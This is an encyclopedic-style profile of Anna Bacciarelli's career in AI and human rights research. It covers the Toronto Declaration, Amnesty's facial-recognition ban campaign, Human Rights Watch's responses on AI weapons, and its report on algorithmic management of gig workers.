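# Anna Bacciarelli: a career in AI and human rights

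## Her career in outline: charities, research, grantmaking and a research network

Anna Bacciarelli is a London-based researcher on artificial intelligence (AI) and human rights. She is the Senior Artificial Intelligence Researcher at Human Rights Watch, an international organisation that investigates abuses and presses governments and companies to end them. According to her staff profile, she joined in 2022 and leads the organisation's research on AI worldwide, across all sectors.

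Bacciarelli came to the subject from charity work, managing digital projects and campaigns for the British mental health charity Mind and for Amnesty UK. In 2016 she started Amnesty International's research programme on AI. Between Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, she led grants on AI at the Open Society Foundations, the grantmaking network founded by George Soros. She also co-founded REAL ML, a network of people who study the harm that automated systems do and try to stop it.

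### Four terms from her field

A machine learning system is software that works out its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In a June article for Amnesty, Bacciarelli (2017) gave examples ranging from choosing what people see on Facebook or Netflix to scoring how likely a prisoner is to commit another crime. To build such a score, developers might collect the records of past prisoners, including whether the police arrested them again, and let the software find which details tend to go with a new arrest. The software then gives each new prisoner a score, which a judge can consider. The developers choose the data and the settings, but they may be unable to explain how the system arrived at a particular score. Bacciarelli wrote that this was true of all deep learning, the branch of machine learning that passes data through many layers of simple calculations.

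In openDemocracy's *Human rights and artificial intelligence*, Sherif Elsayed-Ali, who was a deputy director at Amnesty, described two ways such a system can come to discriminate. The data may already reflect past discrimination. If the police patrolled one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will have more arrests on file, and the software will rate them as riskier. A design decision, such as treating an arrest as proof of a crime, can also lead to discrimination, even if nobody meant harm.

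Algorithmic accountability means finding out what automated systems do to people and making those who build or use them answer for it. Bacciarelli's 2017 article gives an example from the US state of Idaho, where about 4,000 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities lost Medicaid support, a form of public health cover, without being told why. Software had produced the cuts. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) took the state to court, and its data scientists found that the software ran on flawed and unrepresentative data. Accountability work can also involve systems that do not learn from data, and Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025) covers automated decision-making in general as well as AI. Amnesty wrote it for journalists, civil society groups and community organisations, partly to help them uncover systems that they suspect are affecting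 people's lives. Uncovering a system is often the first difficulty, because people who lose a benefit may not know that software was involved.

To hold a company accountable for its software, human rights researchers usually turn to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Guiding Principles, states have a duty to protect people's rights, including from abuse by businesses. Companies have a separate responsibility to respect those rights, and people who suffer harm should be able to get redress. For example, if a company sells software that sorts job applications, the state should outlaw discriminatory hiring and enforce the law. The company should make sure that the software does not mark women down, even where the law is weak or unenforced. The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, however, and a company does not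 break the law merely by ignoring them.

A company is supposed to meet its side of this through human rights due diligence. It looks for harm that its business may do to people's rights, acts to prevent it, and reports on what it found and did. Commercial due diligence protects a buyer or an investor from a bad deal, but this kind is meant to protect other people from the company. Elsayed-Ali explained how the procedure carries over to AI in the Toronto Declaration, a 2018 civil society statement on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning. The maker of the job-application software would first work out who might lose by it, then correct what it could, and hand the system to independent auditors if there was a significant risk of abuse. It would also publish technical specifications, its data sources and samples of the training data.

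### Mind, Amnesty UK and Amnesty International

Human Rights Watch has published at least three versions of Bacciarelli's profile, and the older ones are more useful on her early career. In the oldest, Human Rights Watch credited her with ten years of managing large digital projects and public campaigns for Amnesty UK and Mind. The current profile has only a line about digital projects and campaigns for "UK human rights NGOs", without naming them or saying how long she did this work. That label fits Amnesty UK better than Mind, which mainly supports people with mental health problems and campaigns on their behalf.

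The current profile places this work before the research post at Amnesty International. If the ten years ran up to 2016, she began in about 2006, but that is an inference, as is any view about which charity came first. All three versions use the phrase "digital development", which probably means building websites and online services, not development aid. Her published biographies do not mention her education.

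Amnesty appears twice in this history because it is more than one organisation. Amnesty UK is the national section, which campaigns and raises money in Britain. Amnesty International's secretariat, which also has its main office in London, does research across the world. Bacciarelli set up the work on AI on the international side. Her byline there in June 2017 was "Engagement Lead, Technology and Human Rights". Older profiles give her title as "AI, Big Data and Human Rights Researcher", with responsibility for research, policy and advocacy on algorithms, automation and biometrics (identifying people by their faces or other physical features).

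Human Rights Watch uses neither title in its current profile of her. It calls her Amnesty's first researcher on AI and algorithmic accountability, and dates the research programme to 2016. This is compatible with the 2017 byline, though the byline suggests that her job initially involved outside contacts as much as investigation. In that article she invited technologists and AI researchers to work with Amnesty on human rights principles for AI, as one would expect of an engagement lead. She may have held the titles in succession, or the later one may have replaced a provisional label for the same work.

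Staff profiles like these are normally based on text that the person supplies, so three versions on one employer's website count as one source. The short byline, which Amnesty published at the time, confirms that she was working there on technology and human rights by mid-2017.

### The Open Society Foundations

The profiles differ again on her next post. In the two older versions, she is Technology Program Manager at the Open Society Foundations, working on grants and strategy for AI, equity, and the accountability of technology companies and their products. In the current version, she is AI Program Manager, and AI is the only subject listed. These are almost certainly two descriptions of one job. "Technology Program Manager" is more likely to be the formal title, because Human Rights Watch published that description nearer the time.

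The middle version of the biography listed her as a Senior Researcher at Human Rights Watch but kept the old account of her past. The Open Society job was described as an AI job only in the version that gave her present post as Senior Artificial Intelligence Researcher. The most likely explanation is that somebody rewrote the biography to fit her present field. The new wording is not necessarily wrong, but someone who reads only the current profile will think her Open Society work was narrower than it probably was.

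None of the three versions includes the date when she left Amnesty or the date when she joined Open Society. The known dates are 2016, when she began the AI programme at Amnesty, and 2022, when she joined Human Rights Watch.

A programme manager at a foundation helps to decide how it spends money on a particular problem. The work usually begins with a strategy that sets out what the foundation hopes to change and which kinds of organisation might change it. The manager then looks for suitable groups, invites proposals, reviews their plans and budgets, and recommends grants, which somebody more senior has to approve in most large foundations. Afterwards the manager follows the grantees' progress and may introduce them to one another or to other funders. A grantmaker on AI has an indirect influence, and may well determine whether anybody has the money to investigate a welfare algorithm.

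Bacciarelli was one of several people who handled technology grants at Open Society. Another was Johanna Pruessing, whose work gives some idea of what a technology portfolio there contained. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *Welcome Johanna!*, she spent nearly five years at the foundations and led grants on digital surveillance, algorithmic harms and cross-border digital repression. Her grants covered Europe and Central Asia, while Bacciarelli's were global.

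No known grant or strategy document has Bacciarelli's name on it. According to Human Rights Watch's profiles, she led grantmaking on AI, but they don't show which organisations she chose to fund or how much they received. It would therefore be a mistake to credit her with Open Society's spending on AI in those years.

### REAL ML

The Idaho case needed lawyers who could sue a state and data scientists who could analyse its software, and few organisations employ both. REAL ML tries to bring such people together. The name stands for Research, Engagement, Advocacy and Lived Experience in Machine Learning, where "lived experience" means what people know about an automated system because it has affected them. Code for Science and Society, the US non-profit that now hosts REAL ML, describes the network's members as researchers and practitioners from many countries, including data scientists, policy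 experts and investigative journalists. They meet mostly at events, the main one being an annual workshop that REAL ML first held in 2019.

In a statement for the same announcement, Bacciarelli said that she and her colleagues founded REAL ML to help uncover the effects of AI on people and communities. She asked about the long-term consequences of rolling out "powerful, experimental tech in all kinds of settings", and how people could push back against harmful uses. REAL ML gives people who investigate these effects training, contacts and support from their peers, but does not appear to run investigations under its own name.

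There is no published list of the founders. Human Rights Watch calls Bacciarelli a co-founder, and she herself speaks of "we". The obvious candidate for another is Vidushi Marda, a lawyer who has studied machine learning in India, China and Myanmar, and whose work the Supreme Court of India cited in a ruling on the right to privacy. But Data & Society's *Vidushi Marda* has her as co-executive director, without the word "founder". Deborah Raji, a computer scientist known for her audits of facial recognition software, was there from the start in some capacity, since Raji includes the 2019 and 2021 workshops in her CV among those of which she was a main organiser. (Whether somebody else organised one in 2020, or the pandemic got in the way, is unclear.)

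The network seems to have been fairly loosely organised at first. The Social Science Research Council's *Vidushi Marda*, an older biography from Marda's time at the freedom of expression organisation ARTICLE 19, lists her as a member of REAL ML's steering committee. By the time the network moved to Code for Science and Society, it had two co-executive directors, Bacciarelli and Marda, and an advisory committee of four.

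Raji was one of the four, as was Alix Dunn, who founded the consultancy Computer Says Maybe. The other two had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. William Isaac was a research scientist on its ethics team, according to the Social Science Research Council's *William Isaac*. Brittany Smith had led its partnerships on AI policy, human rights and racial justice before she became policy director at the research institute Data & Society, according to Data & Society's *Brittany Smith*. Advisers like these know how AI companies work, which helps a network that wants to hold developers to account, but a sceptic could object that they are close to those companies.

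Code for Science and Society is REAL ML's fiscal sponsor. In a fiscal sponsorship, an established non-profit receives grants on a project's behalf and handles matters such as accounts and contracts, so the project's organisers do not have to set up their own legal body. In its undated announcement, Code for Science and Society described REAL ML as a young organisation that still had to build up its infrastructure. It also called REAL ML the first network of its kind, as one would expect of a sponsor welcoming a new partner, but did not compare it with other networks.

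The money came from four American funders: the MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and the Open Society Foundations. Bacciarelli worked at the Open Society Foundations at some point before 2022. The date of Open Society's grant and the names of the staff who handled it are not public, so there is no basis for counting it among the grants she made or assuming she was involved in the decision.

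She still runs REAL ML alongside her job at Human Rights Watch. In the older profiles she "co-leads" it, and in the current one she "runs" it, which might mean that Marda has stepped back or might only be shorter wording. The current profile describes the network as a community of practice committed to equity and "decoloniality", meaning roughly that researchers should not treat Europe and North America as the source of all expertise. The *REAL ML* entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, listed the network as active under Code for Science and Society in April 2026.

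## Building Amnesty International's research on AI

When Bacciarelli started work on AI in 2016, Amnesty International already had a few people working on technology, mainly on surveillance. *The Journey of Amnesty Tech* (Baker, 2022) traces their work to 2012, when Amnesty hired Tanya O'Carroll as a project officer for technology and human rights. Their first project was Panic Button, a phone app that alerted a human rights defender's contacts in an emergency. The app sent false alerts and Amnesty later retired it, but it gave O'Carroll a chance to talk to senior managers about technology. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance helped persuade them, but Amnesty still took about a year and a half to set up a team made up of O'Carroll and a more senior colleague, Sherif Elsayed-Ali, who gave it half his time. It took another year to add a full-time manager and a researcher.

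Bacciarelli was the first researcher at Amnesty whose job was to study software that helps make decisions about people, whereas the surveillance team studied software used to spy on them. The earliest public accounts of her work date from June 2017, and the programme probably began as little more than her own position.

### The AI and Human Rights Initiative

On 7 June 2017 Salil Shetty, then Amnesty's secretary general, announced an AI and Human Rights Initiative at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. Shetty (2017) said in *Artificial Intelligence for good* that Amnesty would develop human rights principles for AI in discussion with partner organisations around the world. It would also do new research on AI already in use, starting with policing.

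Bacciarelli's article of the same month reads like a plan for this work. She treated artificial general intelligence (machines with human-level intelligence) as science fiction and focused on software that already influenced decisions on parole, benefits and health care. In an early comment on facial recognition, she called it "fairly benign" for tagging friends in photographs but "far more sinister" when the police used it at protests.

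Accounts differ on who started Amnesty's AI work. Digital Podcast introduced Elsayed-Ali as the person who established both Amnesty's technology programme and its AI initiative, while Human Rights Watch credits Bacciarelli with establishing the AI research programme. These accounts can both be true, since she seems to have started the research in 2016 and the initiative was the public project that Amnesty announced a year later. Elsayed-Ali had the seniority to get this kind of work approved. He told Baker that after many years at Amnesty he could "push things through".

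### When Amnesty Tech got its name

Amnesty Tech is Amnesty International's global programme on technology and human rights. CogX's conference biography, *Sherif Elsayed-Ali*, lists him as a co-founder, and the Skoll Foundation describes O'Carroll as another. Baker applies the name retrospectively to everything since 2012. Bacciarelli's byline in June 2017 had only "Technology and Human Rights", and her title in May 2018 was still "Technology and Human Rights Researcher/Advisor". In a statement to a US congressional commission that month, Amnesty International (2018) described the AI and Human Rights Initiative but did not mention Amnesty Tech.

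O'Carroll was director of Amnesty Tech by the summer of 2020, when Baker's interviews took place. The name therefore probably came into general use between mid-2018 and mid-2020, more likely early in that period because Amnesty launched a larger research programme on technology in 2018. Bacciarelli's work on AI began before the name was in use, and became part of the programme now called Amnesty Tech.

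Amnesty Tech had 15 staff in seven countries in 2020, and one of its three teams worked on AI and big data. Rasha Abdul-Rahim, who had previously worked on arms control and policing, led that work, according to GISWatch's *Rasha Abdul-Rahim*. Baker does not mention Bacciarelli, possibly because most of the people Baker quotes had worked on surveillance and digital security.

The programme has since doubled in size. The ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Damini Satija* puts its staff at 30. Satija joined Amnesty to set up its Algorithmic Accountability Lab, which investigates AI in welfare and social security, and later became interim director of Amnesty Tech. Amnesty International's 2025 toolkit draws mainly on the lab's investigations.

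### How the Toronto Declaration was made

The Toronto Declaration set out the principles that Shetty had promised. In his openDemocracy article, Elsayed-Ali recalled that Amnesty had found plenty of interest in AI ethics, including among businesses, but little beyond passing references to human rights. Some people were also starting to argue that AI ethics should vary with culture, which he thought would leave people in some countries with less protection. Amnesty began with discrimination because it was already causing harm.

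The Toronto Declaration's *Authors* page lists five lead drafters: Bacciarelli and Joe Westby of Amnesty, and Fanny Hidvegi, Estelle Massé and Drew Mitnick of Access Now, a digital rights group. They wrote the original document, oversaw the consultation and coordinated the publication. A seven-member steering committee helped decide what the declaration should cover. Its members included Elsayed-Ali, the Cornell researcher Solon Barocas and William Isaac, who later became an adviser to REAL ML.

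On 15 May 2018 the drafters took their text to a one-day meeting at the Toronto offices of Element AI, a Canadian AI company where Elsayed-Ali later became director of partnerships. The *Authors* page lists 32 names for that day, including a Facebook policy manager, a United Nations human rights officer and a researcher from Canada's foreign ministry. Cynthia Wong, a senior internet researcher at Human Rights Watch, also attended. The group discussed the main points and edited sections of the text together. Nobody has published a record of who wrote which paragraph, so Bacciarelli's share of the wording is unknown.

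Amnesty and Access Now launched the declaration the next day, at the opening of RightsCon, a large annual conference on technology and human rights. Access Now (2018) announced two endorsements at the launch, from the Wikimedia Foundation and Human Rights Watch, which Bacciarelli joined four years later. More than ten rights organisations had signed within a week. In *Toronto Declaration* (2018), Human Rights Watch valued the declaration's emphasis on human rights law at a time when most discussion was about ethics.

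The wording of *The Toronto Declaration* became stricter after its launch. The Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion forum, has an early copy whose preamble matches the one Access Now published on launch day. In that copy, a company that finds the risk of discrimination too high "should consider not deploying" its system. In the current text, the company "should not deploy" the system in that context. The current text is still dated 16 May 2018, so a reader could mistake it for the original.

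### What the declaration contains

The current text of the Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, has 59 numbered paragraphs. Its definition of discrimination, taken from a UN committee, covers treating people differently because of their race, sex, national origin or a similar characteristic if this has the "purpose or effect" of impairing their rights. Because the effect is enough, a government or company cannot defend its software by showing that nobody meant any harm.

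The longest part of the Toronto Declaration concerns states. It says that a government using machine learning must check for discrimination before it develops or buys a system, and for as long as the system runs. The government should tell the public where it uses such systems, explain how they reach decisions, and let independent experts audit them. In high-risk settings, it should not use "black box" systems at all, meaning those that nobody can properly scrutinise. It still has these duties when it hires a contractor. It should also regulate how private companies use machine learning.

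Under the declaration, companies should carry out human rights due diligence both before and after a product goes on sale. They should keep testing a system in use, because it can start to discriminate as its surroundings or its data change. If they find that it has discriminated, they should make sure that the people affected know about it and know how to challenge the result.

The last part deals with remedies for people who are harmed. These are hard to provide when nobody can explain how the software reached its result, so states should specify in advance who is legally responsible. Victims should have access to reparation, which can include compensation, penalties for those responsible and guarantees that the harm will not happen again. States should be especially cautious about using machine learning in the courts, since people depend on courts for a remedy.

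Suppose a city council that pays housing benefit wants to buy software that scores each claim for the risk of fraud. Before inviting bids, it studies the software's likely effects and finds that its inspectors have visited one district far more often than the others, so the fraud records the software would learn from are skewed. The council requires every bidder to carry out due diligence and admit outside auditors. One bidder refuses, citing trade secrets, and the council rejects its product because a wrong score could make a tenant lose their home.

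It then tests another product on 1,000 old claims that it knows to be honest. Foreign-born tenants made 200 of them, and the software flags 30 of these as suspicious, or 15%. It flags 40 of the other 800, or 5%. An honest tenant born abroad is therefore three times as likely to face an investigation as other honest tenants. The software has no information about country of birth, but it uses postcodes, and many foreign-born tenants live in the district that inspectors visited most. The seller has to correct this, and if it can't, the council should not use the product.

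If the council goes ahead, it has to announce that it scores claims. It also has to repeat the test regularly, because the software will influence where inspectors go and their findings will become its new data, so an old bias could return. A tenant who loses benefit because of a wrong score must be able to appeal and get redress from the council, even if the seller was at fault.

Amnesty had recently investigated the Gangs Matrix, the London Metropolitan Police's database of suspected gang members, in which an automated process gave each person a risk score. Amnesty found that 78% of the people listed were black, a larger share than in London's population or among those responsible for serious youth violence. It also found few or no safeguards. The statement to Congress does not name the researchers, so it doesn't show that Bacciarelli worked on the case.

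### Does it bind anyone?

At the launch, Bacciarelli called the declaration unique because it set out "tangible and actionable standards" under "binding human rights laws". The declaration itself is not legally binding, however, because two campaigning organisations published it and no parliament passed it.

Her argument, though, was about the law behind the declaration. The drafters cited Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that prohibits discrimination in any field that public authorities regulate. A state that has ratified the treaty is still bound by it when it hands a decision to software. This part of the argument is sound, but it doesn't cover the whole declaration. The treaty does not mention impact assessments or audits, and the drafters introduced many of these as measures that a state's investigation "may include".

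The argument is much weaker for companies, because their responsibility comes from the UN Guiding Principles, which are not law. Access Now went too far when it called the declaration's basis a "global ethics framework that is legally binding" without distinguishing states from companies.

Companies were still wary of it. A year after the launch, Amnesty International's *Ethical AI principles won't solve a human rights crisis* (2019) reported that companies whose staff had helped draft it would not publicly endorse it. One objection from the industry was that "it would be used against them to hold them accountable". That fear was reasonable, because campaigners could compare a company's conduct with what it had signed.

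*A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) counted five sets of AI principles from civil society, three of which, including the Toronto Declaration, explicitly adopted a human rights framework.

Some of the same ideas are now in binding law, though it would be hard to prove that the declaration caused this. Impact assessments were already becoming law when it was drafted, and the drafters cited the EU's data protection regulation, which requires them for risky uses of personal data. The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further and, as adopted, obliges public bodies to assess the effect of many high-risk AI systems on fundamental rights before using them. Amnesty was not satisfied, and its adviser Mher Hakobyan said in a statement (Amnesty International, 2024) that the Act "fails to take basic human rights principles on board".

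The closest legal successor is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In its *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers* (2024), Amnesty International welcomed the plan for a first binding human rights instrument on AI. The Council adopted the convention the following month, but it binds only the states that ratify it.

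### The call to ban facial recognition for mass surveillance

On 11 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amnesty called for a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance. Police departments across the United States were using the technology to identify protesters. San Francisco, Oakland and several other American cities had already restricted it.

The ban would cover "use, development, production, sale and export", so it would apply to the companies that make the technology as well as the police. It is limited to technology used for mass surveillance by the police or other state agencies. It would not cover unlocking a phone with one's face or, apparently, a shop scanning its customers. It is less clear whether the ban should apply when detectives compare a photograph of one suspect with a database. Amnesty International objected to bulk monitoring "without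 individualized reasonable suspicion". The detectives suspect one person, but most of the people in a large database may have done nothing wrong.

Amnesty's first reason was discrimination. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had found that false matches were more common for women and for African Americans, and most common for African American women. Researchers at Georgetown University had found that black people were over-represented on police watchlists, so even an accurate system would pick them out more often.

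The second reason would apply even if the technology made no errors. Amnesty regards indiscriminate mass surveillance as a disproportionate interference with privacy in every case, and it argued that better accuracy might only mean more effective surveillance of people the police already watch too closely. It also expected people to stay away from protests if they lost their anonymity in a crowd. This is plausible, but the statement relies on a UN expert's opinion and includes no measurement of how many people stay away.

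Police forces such as the Metropolitan Police disagree, arguing that live facial recognition helps officers find missing people and people wanted for serious crimes. Cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist, an officer checks any match before acting, and the system deletes the facial data of people who do not match. These forces see the technology as a faster version of an officer looking out for a wanted person, and they think good testing can deal with the bias.

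If a camera scans 50,000 people and wrongly flags one in 10,000, five innocent people may have to explain themselves to an officer. Better software might reduce the five to one. That would address Amnesty's first reason but not its second, because the police would still have scanned 50,000 people, nearly all of whom they had no reason to suspect. The main disagreement is over whether a scan that lasts a moment and leaves no record is a serious intrusion, and arrest figures cannot settle that.

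According to an older Human Rights Watch profile, Bacciarelli led research at Amnesty that included "evidence and analysis" behind the call for a ban. Amnesty's statement doesn't confirm this, since neither the web version nor the Amnesty International copy with footnotes credits an author or researcher. The claim is believable because biometrics was part of her job and she had written about police use of facial recognition in 2017. But it rests on a staff profile, whereas the Toronto Declaration's own website names her as a lead drafter.

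When Amnesty launched Ban the Scan in January 2021, the campaign's public face was Matt Mahmoudi, the organisation's researcher on AI and human rights, rather than Bacciarelli. In Amnesty International's *Ban dangerous facial recognition technology that amplifies racist policing*, he said that New Yorkers should be able to go about their lives without facial recognition tracking them. Amnesty and its partners in the city wanted a law to stop the police using the technology for mass surveillance.

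The EU's AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places but allows exceptions. Amnesty International (2026) criticised the Act's exemption for migration, saying that migrants often serve as "testing grounds" for biometric identification. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded on 14 September 2026 that the country needed an AI bill to protect human rights. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments.

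## Research and public positions at Human Rights Watch

Bacciarelli joined Human Rights Watch in 2022 as a Program Manager in its Technology and Human Rights Division. The organisation had already been working on AI for several years. A Human Rights Watch profile that gives her this title also lists an article she published on 29 September 2023, so she held the post until at least that autumn.

She later became a Senior Researcher, and by May 2025 her division was called Technology, Rights and Investigations. The date of her present title, Senior Artificial Intelligence Researcher, is less certain. The BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons* called her a "senior AI researcher" in February 2025, but that may be a journalist's shorthand. A version of her Human Rights Watch profile that lists a May 2025 report still gave her title as Senior Researcher, so the longer title must have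 been added later. It appears under a heading that still reads "Senior Researcher", and may reflect a change in her duties more than a promotion.

### The 2023 interview on generative AI

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Human Rights Watch published *Pandora's Box*, an interview with Bacciarelli about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video on request). She said the technology in many ways extended familiar problems with machine learning, namely surveillance, discrimination and a lack of accountability when things go wrong.

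She traced the discrimination to the training data. Companies had trained their models on huge amounts of internet material, which covers some people's lives much better than others'. Wikipedia, for example, has far more about men and richer countries, despite efforts to correct this. Without careful filtering, a model will repeat the imbalance, much as crime-prediction software repeats the skew in arrest records. Bias in a chatbot is harder to challenge, though, because its answers are not decisions that people can appeal.

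On privacy, she pointed out that people had no obvious way to learn whether a company had used their writing or pictures, or to have them removed. Users could also reveal something sensitive through a long series of ordinary questions. She advised people to assume, as a precaution, that companies would use whatever they typed to train their models. She said there was too little information to know how far companies could link the material to individuals.

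She also worried that people would trust chatbots too much because they sound authoritative and somewhat human. A judge in Colombia had said he consulted ChatGPT while preparing a judgment, and a woman in Belgium had said her husband died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Both cases came from news reports, and neither shows how much the software influenced what happened. Her concern about fake images was closer to her employer's work, because human rights investigators use photographs and videos as evidence. She expected convincing fakes to make abuses harder to prove.

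The strongest evidence of harm concerned the people who help build these systems. *Time* magazine had reported that OpenAI outsourced data labelling for ChatGPT to a company called Sama, whose workers in Kenya sifted through toxic material, some for less than $2 an hour. Bacciarelli said every company has a responsibility to provide a living wage.

She wanted companies to show, before releasing a product, that they had identified its risks to human rights and were reducing them. She also wanted them to let independent experts examine their training data, the values behind the design and the way they moderate content. She asked governments to turn the UN Guiding Principles into binding law for all technology, not only AI. She gave the example of OpenAI strengthening ChatGPT's privacy controls after Italy banned the chatbot over data protection, which suggests why law might work better than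 persuasion.

Bacciarelli said that companies were releasing products that were "simply not safe for general use", but she offered no test for deciding when a product would be safe enough. Without such a test, a regulator would struggle to tell a company what it had to fix.

Neither Bacciarelli nor the interviewer raised longer-term dangers, such as people losing control of advanced AI or AI causing human extinction. Her closest published comment on the subject is from 2017, when she treated human-level AI as science fiction. It is unclear from the interview whether she had since changed her mind, and her silence does not show that she dismissed these dangers.

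### Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance

In 2023, Bacciarelli mentioned Google's commitment not to release AI whose purpose contravenes human rights. She said that relying on companies to follow their own principles "puts too much trust in self-governance". Google withdrew the commitment on 4 February 2025.

It had been part of Google's 2018 list of "applications we will not pursue", which also ruled out AI for weapons and some kinds of surveillance. According to an excerpt in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google changes policies to allow AI for weapons and surveillance* (2025), Google now promises instead "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with, among other things, users' goals and widely accepted principles of human rights.

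Bacciarelli told the BBC that it was a worrying change for an industry leader "to abandon red lines it set for itself". She very probably wrote *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons*, Human Rights Watch's longer response. *Google's Willingness To Develop AI For Weapons Raises Concerns* (2025), published by the Indian news site OdishaBytes a week after the change, credits her with several sentences that match the Human Rights Watch article word for word.

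The article argues for explicit prohibitions on the grounds that some uses of AI are too risky to attempt, because people are still discovering what the technology does. Military systems may rely on incomplete or faulty data, and they make it harder to establish who was responsible for a decision that killed somebody. A prohibition prevents a company from taking such risks, whereas oversight and due diligence manage them after the company has decided to take them.

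A prohibition is also easier for employees to hold a company to. Under the old list, an engineer told to work on a weapon could point to a sentence that forbade it. Under the new wording, the engineer would have to argue that the oversight was not "appropriate", and a manager could disagree. Human Rights Watch conceded that nobody outside Google knew how closely it had followed the old principles, but noted that employees had at least been able to cite them. Google's staff had shown in 2018 that pressure from inside could work, when thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, an AI contract with the Pentagon, and Google did not renew it.

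Google did name some methods for making its products "align with" human rights, so the article's complaint that it had not explained how is slightly unfair. But the methods are too vague for an outsider to tell whether Google has kept its word.

James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, wrote in a blog post that the principles needed updating because the technology had evolved since 2018. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and said democracies should lead, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. Companies and governments that share these values, they wrote, should therefore work together on AI that "protects people, promotes global growth and supports national security".

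This is a serious argument. If a democracy's best engineers refuse all military work, its armed forces may have to use worse systems or fall behind an opponent with fewer scruples. A month earlier, British MPs had concluded from the war in Ukraine that AI gives a serious advantage on the battlefield. But the argument supports some military work by some companies, and it doesn't show that Google had to remove every prohibition to do such work. Google could have kept a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, for instance, while helping with logistics or defence against cyberattacks.

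Bacciarelli also concluded that voluntary principles cannot replace "regulation and binding law", which is hard to dispute after this episode. Google made the promise on its own and could withdraw it without anyone's approval or any penalty. A legislature can also repeal a law, but it has to do so in public and with a vote.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the US Department of Defense use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The department rejected those limits on 27 February 2026. Bacciarelli and Verity Coyle responded on 3 March in Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). They took the decision as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to maintain meaningful safeguards in developing weapons, and called on governments to strengthen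 protection for civilians.

The dispute shows a difficulty in relying on law. Bacciarelli had wanted governments to set limits that companies would not set for themselves, but here the government was the customer that wanted fewer limits. National law may be of little help in such a case, and the remaining option, international rules, binds only the states that accept them.

Anthropic's two exclusions were also fairly narrow. The United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran the day after the Pentagon's decision. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in June, American forces reportedly used Claude, as part of a Palantir system, to identify priority targets and help select munitions. A person still made the final decision, so the system would not count as a fully autonomous weapon.

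The briefing has no named author. It cites the piece by Bacciarelli and Coyle in a footnote, but its recommendations are the organisation's rather than hers personally. Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states can guarantee meaningful human control.

A human who approves each strike may have too little time to judge it. The magazine *+972* reported that Israeli intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant in Gaza, often checking only that the target was male. The laws of war require an attacker to take all feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch said an army cannot claim that it had no time for a longer check if it created the time pressure itself by choosing a faster method.

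### *The Gig Trap*

*The Gig Trap*, published in May 2025, is the longest Human Rights Watch publication that credits Bacciarelli. It is about drivers and delivery workers in the United States who do platform work, meaning paid tasks that an app assigns. Lena Simet, a senior researcher on economic justice, and Amos Toh, formerly a senior researcher on technology, researched and wrote it. Bacciarelli "provided research and editorial guidance and contributed to writing". An older version of her profile lists the study under "Reports Authored", which overstates her role. The in-person interviews took place in Texas between May and July 2021, before she joined the organisation.

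The study covers seven companies: Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Shipt, Favor and Amazon Flex. Simet, Toh and their colleagues interviewed 95 workers between 2021 and 2023, including 65 in Texas and 15 in California. They chose Texas because it has some of the weakest labour protections in the country and because most earlier research had looked at expensive coastal cities.

#### How the apps assign jobs

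A worker's income depends heavily on which jobs the app offers. Shipt, a grocery delivery service, averages each worker's last 50 customer ratings, leaving out the lowest, and offers the most lucrative orders to the workers with the highest averages. Elizabeth S., who worked for Shipt in Michigan, said that she got very few offers after two customers gave her four stars out of five. If her other 48 ratings were perfect, her average would have dropped only from 5 to about 4.98. But a small drop can cost a worker a lot of money if enough others nearby have a perfect score. Another worker said that a customer gave her one star because the shop was out of stock.

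Other companies use targets. To get priority for DoorDash's best-paid deliveries, a worker in its pilot scheme had to accept at least 70% of offers, complete 95% of accepted orders, keep a rating of 4.7 and make 100 deliveries in 30 days. Someone who turns down too many badly paid orders will miss the first target and then see fewer well-paid ones, even though a company can describe this worker as free to refuse any job.

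Uber also matches drivers with passengers partly by using past behaviour to predict how likely a driver is to accept. Researchers at Columbia University warned that such a system could learn the lowest pay each driver will take and offer no more than that. Human Rights Watch reported this as a risk but did not show that Uber does it.

#### How the apps set pay

Until 2021 a Shipt worker received $5 for an order plus 7.5% of its value, so anyone could calculate that a $100 order paid $12.50. Shipt now bases pay on its software's estimate of the time and effort involved. In 2022 Uber similarly replaced fixed rates for time and distance with pay that its software calculates for each trip, based partly on demand at the destination. Uber would not give the researchers a full list of the factors. Six of the seven companies set pay in a similar way. The seventh, Amazon Flex, pays a flat $18 to $25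 an hour, depending on location.

Human Rights Watch ran an online survey in Texas from December 2022 to March 2023 to find out what workers earned. The drivers' association Rideshare Drivers United helped design the survey and hired a worker in each of three cities to recruit others. In total, 476 people answered at least one question. After removing fraudulent, ineligible and extreme responses, the researchers had 127 left.

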